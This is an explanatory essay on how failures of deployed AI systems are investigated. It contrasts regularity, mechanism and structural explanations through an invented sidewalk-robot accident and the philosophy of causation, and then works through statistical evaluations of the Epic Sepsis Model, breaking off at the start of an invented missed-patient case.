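# How failures of deployed AI systems are explained

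## Why deployed failures are hard to explain, and three ways of explaining them

AI systems now operate in hospitals, on roads and inside other people's software, where they sometimes fail in ways that injure or mislead people. Explaining such a failure means finding out what caused it. Those who try include the developers' own engineers, academic statisticians, accident boards and courts, and they borrow most of their methods from older fields such as epidemiology, debugging and air-crash investigation. The work is hard for all of them because the failure has already happened, in a setting that nobody controlled, and they can rarely reproduce it.

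Philosophers of science have long asked how much anyone can learn about causes under that limitation. An invented example helps show what the question means in practice.

### A robot stops on a crossing

Suppose a company runs small wheeled robots that carry groceries along pavements. One wet evening, a robot drives onto a pedestrian crossing, stops halfway and stays there for forty seconds. Ten seconds after it stops, a cyclist swerves around it, falls and breaks a wrist.

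A data analyst at the company starts with the trip records, which cover 100,000 crossings. On wet evenings the robots stopped midway 60 times in 20,000 crossings, or 3 in every 1,000. At all other times they stopped 16 times in 80,000, or 0.2 in every 1,000. The analyst reports that the robot stopped because it was out on a wet evening, when robots of this type stop fifteen times as often. This is a *regularity-based explanation*, which explains a failure by showing that failures of its kind regularly accompany certain conditions.

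An engineer opens the log of this one robot instead. The headlights of a waiting car lit up the wet white paint, and the camera software reported the bright patch as an object 1.5 metres ahead. The driving software has a rule to halt for any object within two metres, so the robot halted and sent a request for help to a remote operator, who took forty seconds to answer. This is a *mechanism-based explanation*, which consists of the parts, what each did, and the order in which this led to the failure.

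A safety inspector spends the week talking to staff and learns that the company employs one remote operator for every thirty robots. Its contract with the city sets a fine for hitting a pedestrian but none for blocking a road. One team writes the camera software and another writes the driving software, and neither is responsible for deciding what a robot should do after it stops in traffic. These conditions made "halt and wait" a sensible choice for everyone who designed part of the robot, and they meant that a robot would eventually block a road. The inspector's account is a *structural explanation* because it covers the arrangement of roles, incentives, rules and technical connections within which the parts acted.

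All three accounts can be true together, and they are useful for different things. The company can learn from the analyst's figures when to keep the robots indoors, even if nobody finds out about the glare. The engineer's account shows the company how to repair the camera software. If the company made only that repair, though, the next false object, such as a plastic bag, would still strand a robot for another forty seconds. The inspector's account also covers the plastic bag, but it doesn't explain why this robot stopped on this Tuesday when the rest of the fleet got across.

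### What an experiment would add

Checking any of these accounts properly would require an experiment that varies one suspected cause and holds everything else fixed, so that only that cause could have changed the outcome. To test the glare explanation, one robot would make two hundred runs at one crossing with the same wet paint, a hundred with a parked car's headlights on and a hundred with them off. Roy Bhaskar, the philosopher who founded critical realism, says in Buch-Hansen's interview with him, *Critical realism in the social sciences* (2005), that the experimenter tries to get "closed access to one specific mechanism" by keeping all the others out.

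When a cyclist falls while riding round a stalled robot on a working street, the failure is hard to reproduce. Nobody can repeat the input exactly, because the log holds the camera frames but not the angle of a nearby car or the depth of a puddle. Pedestrians who have seen robots stall begin to walk round them, and drivers begin to edge forward. The software changes even faster than people's behaviour, and a company that updates its fleet every week may have no robot left running the version that failed. If the update itself was suspected of causing the failure, the company will have withdrawn it within hours, which rightly protects other cyclists but makes the failure harder to study. It would also be unethical to send another cyclist round the robot to see whether she falls.

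Time and money also limit which explanations can be tested, especially structural ones. *Teaching Software Metrology* (Ralph, Kuutila and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a researcher who has built a tool for finding bugs. The researcher can easily check whether the tool finds more bugs than its competitors. Checking whether it makes software projects succeed would take hundreds of teams, randomly assigned to use the tool or not, and perhaps five years. Each step between finding bugs and project success also has other causes. Users' satisfaction, for example, depends on design, features and price as well as on bugs. Outcomes closer to the suspected cause are easier to test, but the tests teach us less. In the robot's case, an engineer can test in an afternoon whether glare makes it detect an object that isn't there. Testing whether assigning one operator to thirty robots leads to injuries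 would require a trial that no company is likely to run.

Recorded data can partly solve this problem. In a *replay*, engineers run recorded inputs through the system or a copy of it again, with one condition changed. For example, they can feed Tuesday's frames to last month's camera software and see whether it also reports an object. But the recording contains only what the camera saw given what the robot did. If the robot had kept going, its camera would have filmed the far kerb getting closer, and engineers don't have those frames.

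A street is thus an *open environment*, a setting where many causes act together and investigators can neither hold them fixed nor keep new ones out. What anyone can say about causes there depends on what a causal law is.

### Hume, Hempel and the missing law

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, looked for a link between cause and effect and found only that events of one kind regularly follow events of another. Later philosophers drew from him the regularity view, which holds that a causal law is just this constant conjunction.

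Carl Hempel developed a theory of explanation based on general laws, in work that includes a 1942 paper on the role of such laws in history. His approach dominated the philosophy of science during his two decades at Princeton, which began in 1955 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Carl Hempel*). In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanation aims to answer "why?" and not only "what?". One of their examples is an oar that looks bent where it enters the water. Its bent look follows from the law of refraction and the facts that the oar is straight and partly under water. In *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, Hempel (1962) called this the covering-law model, in which explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and information about particular facts.

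To explain the robot's stop under the covering-law model, the analyst would need a law such as "robots of this type halt on wet evenings". No such law holds, because the robot completed 997 of every 1,000 wet-evening crossings. Hempel also allowed inductive explanations, which use statistical laws, but a failure rate of 3 in 1,000 does not help much there either. *Explanatory Mechanisms* (Mingers, 2011), following the philosopher Wesley Salmon, describes Hempel's kind of explanation as an argument that the event was to be expected, and a stop in mid-road was not to be expected on any evening. Most of the failures that people care about are also rare, so the covering-law model suits them poorly.

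### Bhaskar's argument from experiments

Bhaskar's attack on the regularity view focused on experiments, which its defenders thought supported their view. He told Buch-Hansen that philosophers since the seventeenth century had treated experience as sacrosanct and, when pressed, had said they meant experimental experience, but that very few had analysed what an experiment involves.

Bhaskar's argument is scattered across his books, and *Reconstructing Bhaskar's Transcendental Analysis of Experimental Activity* (McWherter, 2012) puts it in order. The argument starts from four assumptions that a believer in regularities would normally grant. Experiments are an intelligible and important part of science. Scientists bring about the sequences of events they observe in experiments. These sequences are regular, so anyone who repeats the set-up will see B follow A again. Scientists learn something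 about causal laws from these regular sequences.

Scientists build apparatus to see B follow A, which they wouldn't need to do if B followed A everywhere. This suggests that B often fails to follow A outside the laboratory. Bhaskar called a domain with constant conjunctions a closed system and one without them an open system, so this first step implies that the world outside experiments is open to a significant extent.

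A law of nature must be something other than the regular sequence of events that scientists produce in an experiment. If the two were the same, scientists would create the law by running the experiment, when they meant to discover it. They could also overturn a law by accident. For example, Coulomb's law describes the force between two electric charges, and experimenters test it with a torsion balance, which hangs on a twisting fibre. An assistant who bumps the fibre disrupts the sequence, but nobody thinks he has overturned Coulomb's law.

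Scientists apply what they learn in the laboratory to places where the same sequence of events doesn't occur. Under Galileo's law, all bodies fall with the same uniform acceleration, but autumn leaves hardly ever do, because the air pushes them about while gravity pulls them down. Bhaskar concluded that what holds in both places is a tendency, a way of acting that a thing has because of what it is, and that other causes can mask.

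Applied to the robot, this explains the figure that the covering-law model could not. The camera software has a tendency to mistake glare for an object even at noon in July, when there is no glare to trigger it. On many wet evenings it reports a false object that disappears before the driving software acts on it, and the robot keeps going. Occasionally the object lasts long enough that the robot stops. A cause can therefore operate on nearly every wet evening but stop the robot in only three crossings out of a thousand. An investigator would need the logs to see that the same fault keeps recurring, mostly without consequence, because the pattern of stops alone would show only a weak association.

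The political theorist Alex Callinicos objected that Bhaskar's argument begins with a contestable interpretation of what scientists do, and that others may offer their own. McWherter responds by leaving the idea that experimenters "intervene" in nature out of the premises and deriving it later. He concedes that anyone who rejects one of the four assumptions need not accept the conclusion, though it is hard to see which one a working investigator would want to give up. Duindam (2017) raised a Kantian objection. Applying an experimental result outside the experiment presupposes that experience has an order, but that order might come from the mind's activity rather than from the world. If that is right, the objection weakens the claim that mechanisms exist independently of human beings. It does not affect the narrower claim that a law and an observed sequence of events can diverge, which is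 all that accident investigation needs.

A defender of regularities has a better reply, which is that the law was always "B follows A when nothing interferes", so listing every possible interference would leave a regularity without exceptions. That may be right, but it is of little help at the crossing, because nobody there can complete the list or check that each interference was absent. Whatever causation is, people who investigate accidents have to argue from regularities that have exceptions.

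### How open is an open system?

Some regularities are more dependable than others. Much of daily life repeats itself quite dependably, and some critics, including friendly ones, have thought that Bhaskar's division of systems into open and closed leaves no room for this. Jan Karlsson, himself a critical realist, imagined a workplace as a completely open system, where hours, tasks and pay would change from day to day and probably nobody would get any work done. He inferred that real workplaces are partly open and partly closed. Patomäki reports in *Praxis, Politics and the Future* that Pertti Töttö made a similar point about nature. Even the solar system, the standard example of a natural closed system, lies somewhere between fully open and fully closed.

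In *The Critical Realist Conception of Open and Closed Systems*, Fleetwood defends the division of systems into open and closed. He bases it on patterns of events, not on a system's internal structure. A system is closed if its events follow the pattern "whenever x, then y" or "whenever x, then on average y", and open otherwise. Open systems need not be chaotic, because they can show what the economist Tony Lawson calls demi-regularities, rough patterns of the form "whenever x, then sometimes, but not always, y". Karlsson's workplace has many of these, so it can be open and still get its work done. Another critic, Nash, had complained that Lawson never specified how strict a pattern must be to count as a demi-regularity. Fleetwood replies that the social world itself is imprecise, so a precise figure would misdescribe it.

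That reply doesn't quite settle how to classify the wet-evening figures. A rate of 3 in 1,000 fits "sometimes, but not always", but it is also an average that a statistician can put into an equation. Which of Fleetwood's categories it belongs in depends on whether the rate stays constant, and he agrees that this is a question for evidence. In his example, a researcher fits an equation with three variables to data from 2005 to 2010, and it passes every test. When she fits it again to data from 2005 to 2014, one of the variables has the wrong sign. She adds a fourth variable to represent some change in institutions, and the equation passes again. Fleetwood denies that the system was closed all along. He says she has two models of two different sets of conditions, and each regularity was real for as long as it lasted. Following Lawson, he calls this a restricted closure, where "restricted" refers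 to the time and place in which a regularity holds, not to how regular it is. Mohun and Veneziani had taken Lawson's allowance for such cases as an admission that closure comes in degrees.

Much of this dispute is about words, since both sides accept that rough patterns exist and may lapse. But the meaning of "closed" matters. If it just means "regular", then the claim that regularities occur only in closed systems is true by definition, as Fleetwood himself says, and cannot be evidence against Hume. Bhaskar's argument has to rest on the factual premise that strict regularities are scarce outside experiments. It does not need them to be absent, because a single tendency that acts without producing its usual effect, as in the leaf example, is enough to distinguish the law from the sequence of events.

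Partial regularities weaken a pessimistic conclusion that people drew from Bhaskar's early books, that in open systems one can explain the past but predict almost nothing. Patomäki traces how Bhaskar softened his position from a "radical" asymmetry between explanation and prediction in the 1970s to a "categorial" one in 1986. Patomäki also discusses Berth Danermark and colleagues' idea of a "pseudo-closed system", in which organisations arrange people's activities to make events regular and predictable, although less reliably than in a laboratory. Deployed machines usually operate under arrangements like this. For example, the company freezes a software version for a month, the city times the traffic lights, and the robots take the same routes every day. A pattern in the trip records may hold very well under those conditions and then break when somebody changes one of them.

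Regularities are therefore still useful in open environments. Investigators can use them to decide where to look and, for a while, to make forecasts, but they do not establish what produced the pattern.

### Reasoning back from one event

Finding what produced a failure calls for a different sort of inference, called abduction. Mingers traces it to the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who illustrated it with beans: these beans are white, and all the beans in this bag are white, so perhaps these beans came from this bag. The inference is logically invalid, because another bag may hold white beans too. Critical realists have turned abduction into a routine in which the investigator describes the odd event, thinks of mechanisms that would have produced it if they existed, eliminates as many of them as possible and identifies the one that is left.

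A laboratory scientist would eliminate rival explanations by experiment, but the engineer investigating the robot has only its log. How many explanations the engineer can eliminate depends on what the designers chose to record months before the accident. Glare from the headlights would have stopped the robot, but so would a jammed wheel motor or the loss of its positioning signal. If the log shows normal motor currents, the engineer can rule out the jammed motor. If the log doesn't include the strength of the positioning signal, the engineer can't rule out signal loss, however convincing the glare explanation sounds.

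Structural explanations face the same problem and others of their own. Bhaskar told Buch-Hansen that people find social structures, such as the rules of traffic, already in place and then reproduce or transform them through their actions. He added that researchers cannot close social systems experimentally, so they must judge a theory by how well it explains rather than by a simple test of prediction. According to Mingers, such structures can be observed only in the activities they govern, depend on what the participants understand, and belong to particular times and places. The company's staffing ratio is a structure of this kind. It may no longer exist a week after the accident, when the managers have read the inspector's notes, and the inspector will then have only interviews and rosters to argue from.

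### What exactly is the claim?

Investigators also need to be clear about which of two kinds of causal claim they are defending. A *general causal claim* is that one kind of condition tends to produce one kind of failure, for example that glare on wet paint tends to make these robots stop. A *single-case causal claim* is that a particular condition caused a particular failure, for example that glare made this robot stop on Tuesday. The general claim can be true while the single-case claim is false, if the robot stopped on Tuesday because its wheel jammed.

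The trip records show 60 stops in 20,000 wet-evening crossings. At the ordinary rate of 0.2 stops per 1,000 crossings, there would have been about 4. Even if the wet evenings caused all 56 extra stops, about 4 of the 60 had some other cause, and the totals don't show whether Tuesday's stop was one of them.

A single-case claim usually implies a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have happened if some condition had been different. An example is "If the operator had answered within five seconds, the robot would have cleared the crossing before the cyclist arrived." Nobody can observe this directly, because the operator took forty seconds.

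General claims can be wrong for a different reason. Suppose robots with the new software version stop more often than robots with the old one, and the analyst blames the new version. But the company installed the new version first in the city centre, where more cars wait at crossings with their headlights on. The district is then a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the suspected cause and the failure and so can create a misleading association between them. More data of the same kind will not solve this problem. Fleetwood mentions, but sets aside, the case in which some z regularly causes both x and y, so that x and y always occur together even though x does not cause y.

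Investigators can solve this problem when they can make an *intervention*, a change to one factor that affects the outcome only through that factor. If the company tossed a coin for each robot every morning to decide whether to load the old or the new version, the district could no longer influence which version a robot ran. But a change meant as an intervention can easily affect the outcome in other ways. If technicians take robots back to the depot to reinstall the old version and also wipe the camera lenses, fewer stops afterwards may be due to the clean lenses.

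Investigators also have to choose which of many conditions to call "the cause". Patomäki discusses the philosopher J. L. Mackie's example of a house fire that experts attribute to a short circuit. The fire needed oxygen just as much, and in a factory that keeps oxygen out, people would name the oxygen. The choice depends on what people regard as normal and what they can change. Investigators choose the *root cause* in an accident report the same way. It is the cause at which they stop investigating, usually because removing it would prevent recurrence. The engineer might stop at the camera software and the inspector at the staffing ratio, and both could have their facts right.

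One more word needs care, since two groups of researchers use "structural" for different things. In a structural explanation it refers to an organisational and technical arrangement, like the robot company's contract and staffing. Statisticians and computer scientists also speak of a *structural causal model*, which is a set of equations stating how each variable depends on others, and which they use to compute counterfactuals. A very small one for the crossing could look like this. Let $G$ be 1 if there is glare and 0 if not, let $R$ be the operator's reply time in seconds, let $S$ be the number of seconds for which the robot stands in the road, and let $H$ be 1 if the cyclist falls:

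$$S = G \times R, \qquad H = 1 \text{ if } S > 10, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

On Tuesday $G = 1$ and $R = 40$, so $S = 40$ and $H = 1$. If $R$ had been 5 and nothing else had been changed, $S$ would have been 5 and $H$ would have been 0, meaning no fall. The only doubt is whether the equations are right, for instance whether the cyclist would have kept her line behind a robot that had moved off five seconds earlier. A modeller could add an organisational fact by making the staffing ratio a variable that determines $R$, but the model would still not explain why the company staffed the desk as it did.

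### Questions to put to an investigation

Four questions make it possible to compare investigations as different as a hospital study and a crash report. The robot can serve once more.

- What did the investigators observe? The analyst had counts of stops, the engineer had one log, and the inspector had documents and people's recollections.
- What could they vary? The engineer could replay the camera frames through other software. The analyst and the inspector could vary nothing, though a company willing to toss coins could have helped the analyst.
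- Which claim did they make, a general one or one about a single case? The analyst's figures bear on wet evenings in general, and she overreached when she reported why the robot stopped on Tuesday.
- Which rival explanation could they not rule out? For the engineer it was the positioning signal that nobody had logged. For the analyst it was anything else that differs between wet evenings and the rest of the week, such as heavier traffic or older robots brought out of reserve to meet demand. The inspector would have to find a company with the same contract, the same divided teams and far more operators, and see whether its robots stand in the road for just as long.

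## A sepsis model that missed most cases: explanation by statistical patterns

Like the robot company's analyst, outside researchers who evaluate a commercial AI system often have only counts to work with, because they see only the system's output and a record of what happened afterwards. Researchers have published at least half a dozen evaluations of the Epic Sepsis Model, and these show how much can be learned from counts.

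In sepsis, the body's inflammatory response to an infection damages its own organs. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the US. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive, but early signs such as a fast pulse have many other causes. Software that warned doctors a few hours before they noticed the sepsis themselves could save lives.

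### A score every fifteen minutes

Epic Systems makes electronic record software, which hospitals use to store test results, orders and notes. It had 41.3% of the US inpatient market in 2025 (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*). In 2018 the company released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. The first version was a logistic regression, which multiplies each item in the record by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. The items included age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures. Epic calculated the weights from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and every hospital used the same ones.

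The software recalculated the score, which ran from 0 to 100, about every 15 minutes and alerted staff when it reached a threshold. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose 6. In 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals used the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

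*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with what happened to patients at Michigan Medicine. The data covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with signs of inflammation and organ damage.

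Wong, Otles and colleagues' main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis than to a randomly chosen stay without it. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. The team found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

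Their published totals imply the following table for a threshold of six.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| All stays | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Its *sensitivity*, the share of cases it caught, was therefore 33%. Its *specificity*, the share of hospital stays without sepsis that it did not flag, was 83%. It flagged 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

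Doctors caught many of the cases that the model missed. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that about 60% of those 1,709 patients still received timely antibiotics. Of the 843 patients whom the model caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. These patients, 7% of all the cases, are the ones whom an alert could most plausibly have helped.

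### What changed by 2026

All these figures describe version 1. In 2022 Epic released version 2, which combines many small decision trees, uses a newer definition of sepsis and allows each hospital to retrain the model on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, much better than version 1's. But at a threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis.

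In those figures, a case counts as detected if the model flags the patient at any time before sepsis begins, but ward staff have to deal with each alert as it comes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 when measured by patient but 0.62 when measured by individual prediction, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

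Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that more than 100 organisations still used version 1 in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of version 1 and got an AUROC of 0.65. Two of the studies cover overlapping dates at Michigan Medicine, so they are not fully independent, but the third is far larger and gives similar results.

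### Comparing cases with Mill's methods

Version 1 did much worse at Michigan than in Epic's own tests. To find the causes of a difference like this, investigators still compare cases using the methods John Stuart Mill described in *A System of Logic* (1843), usually without naming them.

In the *method of agreement*, the investigator collects cases where the effect occurred and looks for the one circumstance they share. Patrick Lyons and colleagues measured version 1 at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022, and the best AUROC was 0.72, again below Epic's range. Covid-19 was filling hospitals in those years, but it is not a circumstance that all the poor results share, because the Michigan data end in October 2019, before the pandemic.

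This rules out Covid as the only cause but leaves many other candidates. For instance, all ten sets of results came from the same weights and from American hospitals that Epic had not used for its own tests. Mill also saw that an effect can have different causes in different cases, which he called the plurality of causes. Covid might have lowered the scores at the nine hospitals while something else lowered them at Michigan.

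The *method of difference* compares a case where the effect occurred with one where it did not, when the circumstances of the two cases differ in only one respect. Michigan and Epic's test sites can't be compared this way because they differed in patients, years and the definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues came much closer to such a comparison. After their four health systems switched to version 2, version 1 kept calculating scores in the background. Both versions scored the same patients, so differences between patients can't explain why version 2 did better at every site.

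Even so, the two versions differed in several ways. Epic changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis and the use of local data all at once, and Wong, Currey and colleagues say they cannot tell how version 2 would perform without local retraining. Staff also saw version 2's alerts but not version 1's. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of how the study defined sepsis, so some of version 2's predictions may have been counted as correct partly because of the alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they found that sepsis was no more common after the switch than before, which suggests the effect was small. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, raise the same concern about version 1 in two county emergency departments, where it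 also missed many cases.

In the same comparison, version 1 reached an AUROC of 0.84 at one of the four health systems, slightly above Epic's range, but only 0.65 at another. The weights were identical, so something about the hospitals or their patients must also affect performance.

### Nine hospitals and too many differences

Mill's *method of concomitant variation* suits factors that are always present to some degree, like sepsis in a hospital. If an effect rises and falls with a factor, the two are probably connected, either directly or through something else. Lyons and colleagues applied this reasoning to their nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

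Lyons's team later sent each hospital's figures to Patel and colleagues, who published them. Here they are in order of how common sepsis was.

| Hospital | Stays with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The correlation between the two columns is about −0.8, where −1 would be a perfect downward line. Without Hospitals A and B, it is only about −0.2. The pattern therefore comes mostly from these two hospitals, which have a lot of sepsis and poor results, and anything else that sets them apart would fit the figures just as well.

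Nine hospitals are also too few to show which of the three characteristics matters. A hospital with a large cancer centre will tend to have more patients with several illnesses and, because cancer treatment weakens the immune system, more sepsis. To separate these factors, researchers would need some hospitals with many cancer patients and little sepsis, and others with the reverse. A statistician could put all three into one equation, but with nine data points, one unusual hospital could change whether cancer or sepsis rates appeared to matter more. Each factor may confound the others, and so may something nobody recorded, such as how quickly the laboratory returns results.

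### The same model with different patients

It is tempting to conclude from such differences that the model somehow works differently in different hospitals. But much of what people measure about a model depends on its patients. The simplest example is the share of alerts that are correct, which doctors call the positive predictive value. If $p$ is the share of stays with sepsis, then

$$\text{share correct} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}.$$

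The numerator counts the true alerts, and the denominator adds the false ones. Suppose the model runs in three hospitals with 10,000 stays each, and its sensitivity stays at 33% and its specificity at 83%, as at Michigan.

| Stays with sepsis | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 132 | 1,632 | 7.5% |
| 6.6% | 218 | 1,588 | 12% |
| 12% | 396 | 1,496 | 21% |

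Alerts in the third hospital are correct almost three times as often as in the first, although the model distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without equally well in both. The only difference is that more of the third hospital's patients have sepsis, but a manager comparing the two might credit the third hospital's training or record-keeping.

Version 2 of the model had an AUROC of 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. But at the threshold that caught 60% of cases, 20% of the encounters it flagged at MetroHealth involved sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon. Sepsis was less common at MetroHealth, occurring in 1.8% of encounters there and 6.4% at Oregon. If MetroHealth had had Oregon's sepsis rate and kept its own specificity of 96%, about half of its flags would have been correct.

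This arithmetic does not explain what Lyons and colleagues found. The AUROC compares one patient with sepsis to one without, so it doesn't depend on how common sepsis is. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) makes the same point. A higher sepsis rate alone would have raised the share of correct alerts at Hospitals A and B but left the AUROC unchanged.

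The AUROC changes when the mix of patients without sepsis changes. In an invented example, every patient with sepsis gets a score of 5. Patients without sepsis get a 3 if they are otherwise fairly healthy and an 8 if they have cancer, because their pulse and blood counts are already abnormal. In a hospital where 20% of the patients without sepsis have cancer, a patient with sepsis scores higher than 80% of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. In a hospital where 45% have cancer, it is 0.55. Real scores overlap far more, but the example reproduces almost the whole drop from Epic's reported figures to Hospital B's with the same model weights. Lyons and colleagues suggested a similar explanation, that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from the other symptoms of very sick patients.

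A hospital's patients can also change quickly. In April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first Covid patient, Michigan Medicine paused the model's alerts because nurses said they were getting too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* discusses the change in patients as a possible cause, and points out that even accurate alerts can disrupt an understaffed ward.

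### Was the model reading the doctors' minds?

None of this explains why version 1 did so poorly among the patients it had. One suspicion was that it relied partly on what doctors had already done. A doctor who thinks a patient may have sepsis orders a blood culture, a test for lactate (a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen) and perhaps antibiotics. Those orders go into the electronic record, and the model's inputs included antibiotics. The score then rises, and the doctor gets an alert about a patient she is already treating. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist there, said her team suspected that the data encoded doctors' suspicions, perhaps unintentionally.

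Wiens, Kamran and their colleagues tested this on 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis stays, doctors had ordered one of the tests or treatments before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers took the model's highest score in each stay up to a cut-off point, then moved the cut-off earlier so that later predictions no longer counted.

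| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors acted, the model did no better than chance, as one would expect if it depended on their orders. But an earlier cut-off also makes the task harder in other ways. At the time of the first order, the record of a typical patient with sepsis held 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 by the time the patient met the criteria. Taking the highest score in each stay creates a subtler problem. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria within five hours, while those without it typically stayed for 86 hours. If the whole stay counted for patients without sepsis, they had many more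 chances to reach a high score.

Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits but no orders. When they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first order, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Any model would do worse with less data and less time, and the comparison model's drop of 0.09 gives a rough idea of how much. Epic's model dropped by another 0.06, which is the best evidence that it relied on doctors' actions. Its full drop of 0.15 therefore probably overstates the effect of that reliance, since more than half of it may come from having less data and time.

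They also repeated the test with each type of order separately. The AUROC was 0.53 before blood cultures and 0.61 before fluids, and they note that doctors may order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis. The difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because fewer than 30% of patients with sepsis had an order for fluids, and the order usually came a few minutes after they met the criteria, so a cut-off at that point removes hardly any predictions.

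The researchers used a statistical pattern to support a claim about the model's mechanism without looking inside the model. They worked out what pattern to expect if the model used doctors' orders, then used a second model to estimate the pattern if it didn't. A more direct test would be to delete the orders from old records, leave everything else in place and recalculate the scores. Epic told Fierce Healthcare that customers could see the formula and its inputs, so a hospital should be able to run this test.

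Version 2 seems to have less of this problem. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order, its AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 at each site. Version 2 still takes medication and procedure records as inputs, so having such inputs does not by itself make a model depend on them.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 study, arguing that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and that a higher one, with fewer false alerts, would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is a fair point about the number of alerts, although the study's threshold of six was within Epic's recommended range. But the choice of threshold does not explain the AUROC of 0.63, which takes every threshold into account, and at a higher threshold the model would have missed more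 than 67% of the cases.

Epic also cited a 4% reduction in mortality, Healthcare Innovation reported. After the 2024 study, a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that organisations using the model in other ways had published good results for patients. Results could improve even if the model ranks patients poorly, because hospitals that introduce sepsis alerts often train staff and rewrite procedures at the same time, and those changes may reduce deaths. In that case, the improvement wouldn't be evidence that the model's predictions helped.

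The strongest part of Epic's defence concerns the definition of sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers told MedCity News (2021) that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time clinicians intervened. Suppose a doctor becomes suspicious at two o'clock, orders tests at once and starts antibiotics at three. A score that jumps at ten past two is an early warning if sepsis begins at three, but it is too late to count if the patient already met the criteria at two. Karandeep Singh, another of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that "Epic isn't wrong in their analysis", because the two sides disagreed about when sepsis begins.

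Later results show how much the AUROC depends on how it is measured. Kamran and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.87 for version 1, well above Epic's range, just by counting every prediction up to discharge. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 for version 2, depending on which of three sepsis definitions is used. The gap between Michigan's figure and Epic's may therefore be due as much to measurement as to the patients or the model.

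There is no neutral definition of sepsis to settle the dispute. Wong, Currey and colleagues used Sepsis-3, which requires both organ damage and a suspected infection, and they counted an infection as suspected only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If nobody treats a patient's sepsis, the case can't appear in their data as either a success or a failure. Sepsis-3 may also set the onset too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the onset time Sepsis-3 would give. A warning is useful to a doctor only if it comes before the decision to treat, and by that standard the Michigan researchers' criticism of version 1 holds up whichever definition is used.

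### One missed patient

Suppose the family of one of the 1,709 patients asks why the model missed him. This patient is invented, but his case is ordinary. He arrived with an infection, a slightly raised pulse and no fever. The emergency department was busy, and nobody ordered a blood culture until he met the criteria for sepsis. The model's score for him never went above 5.4.

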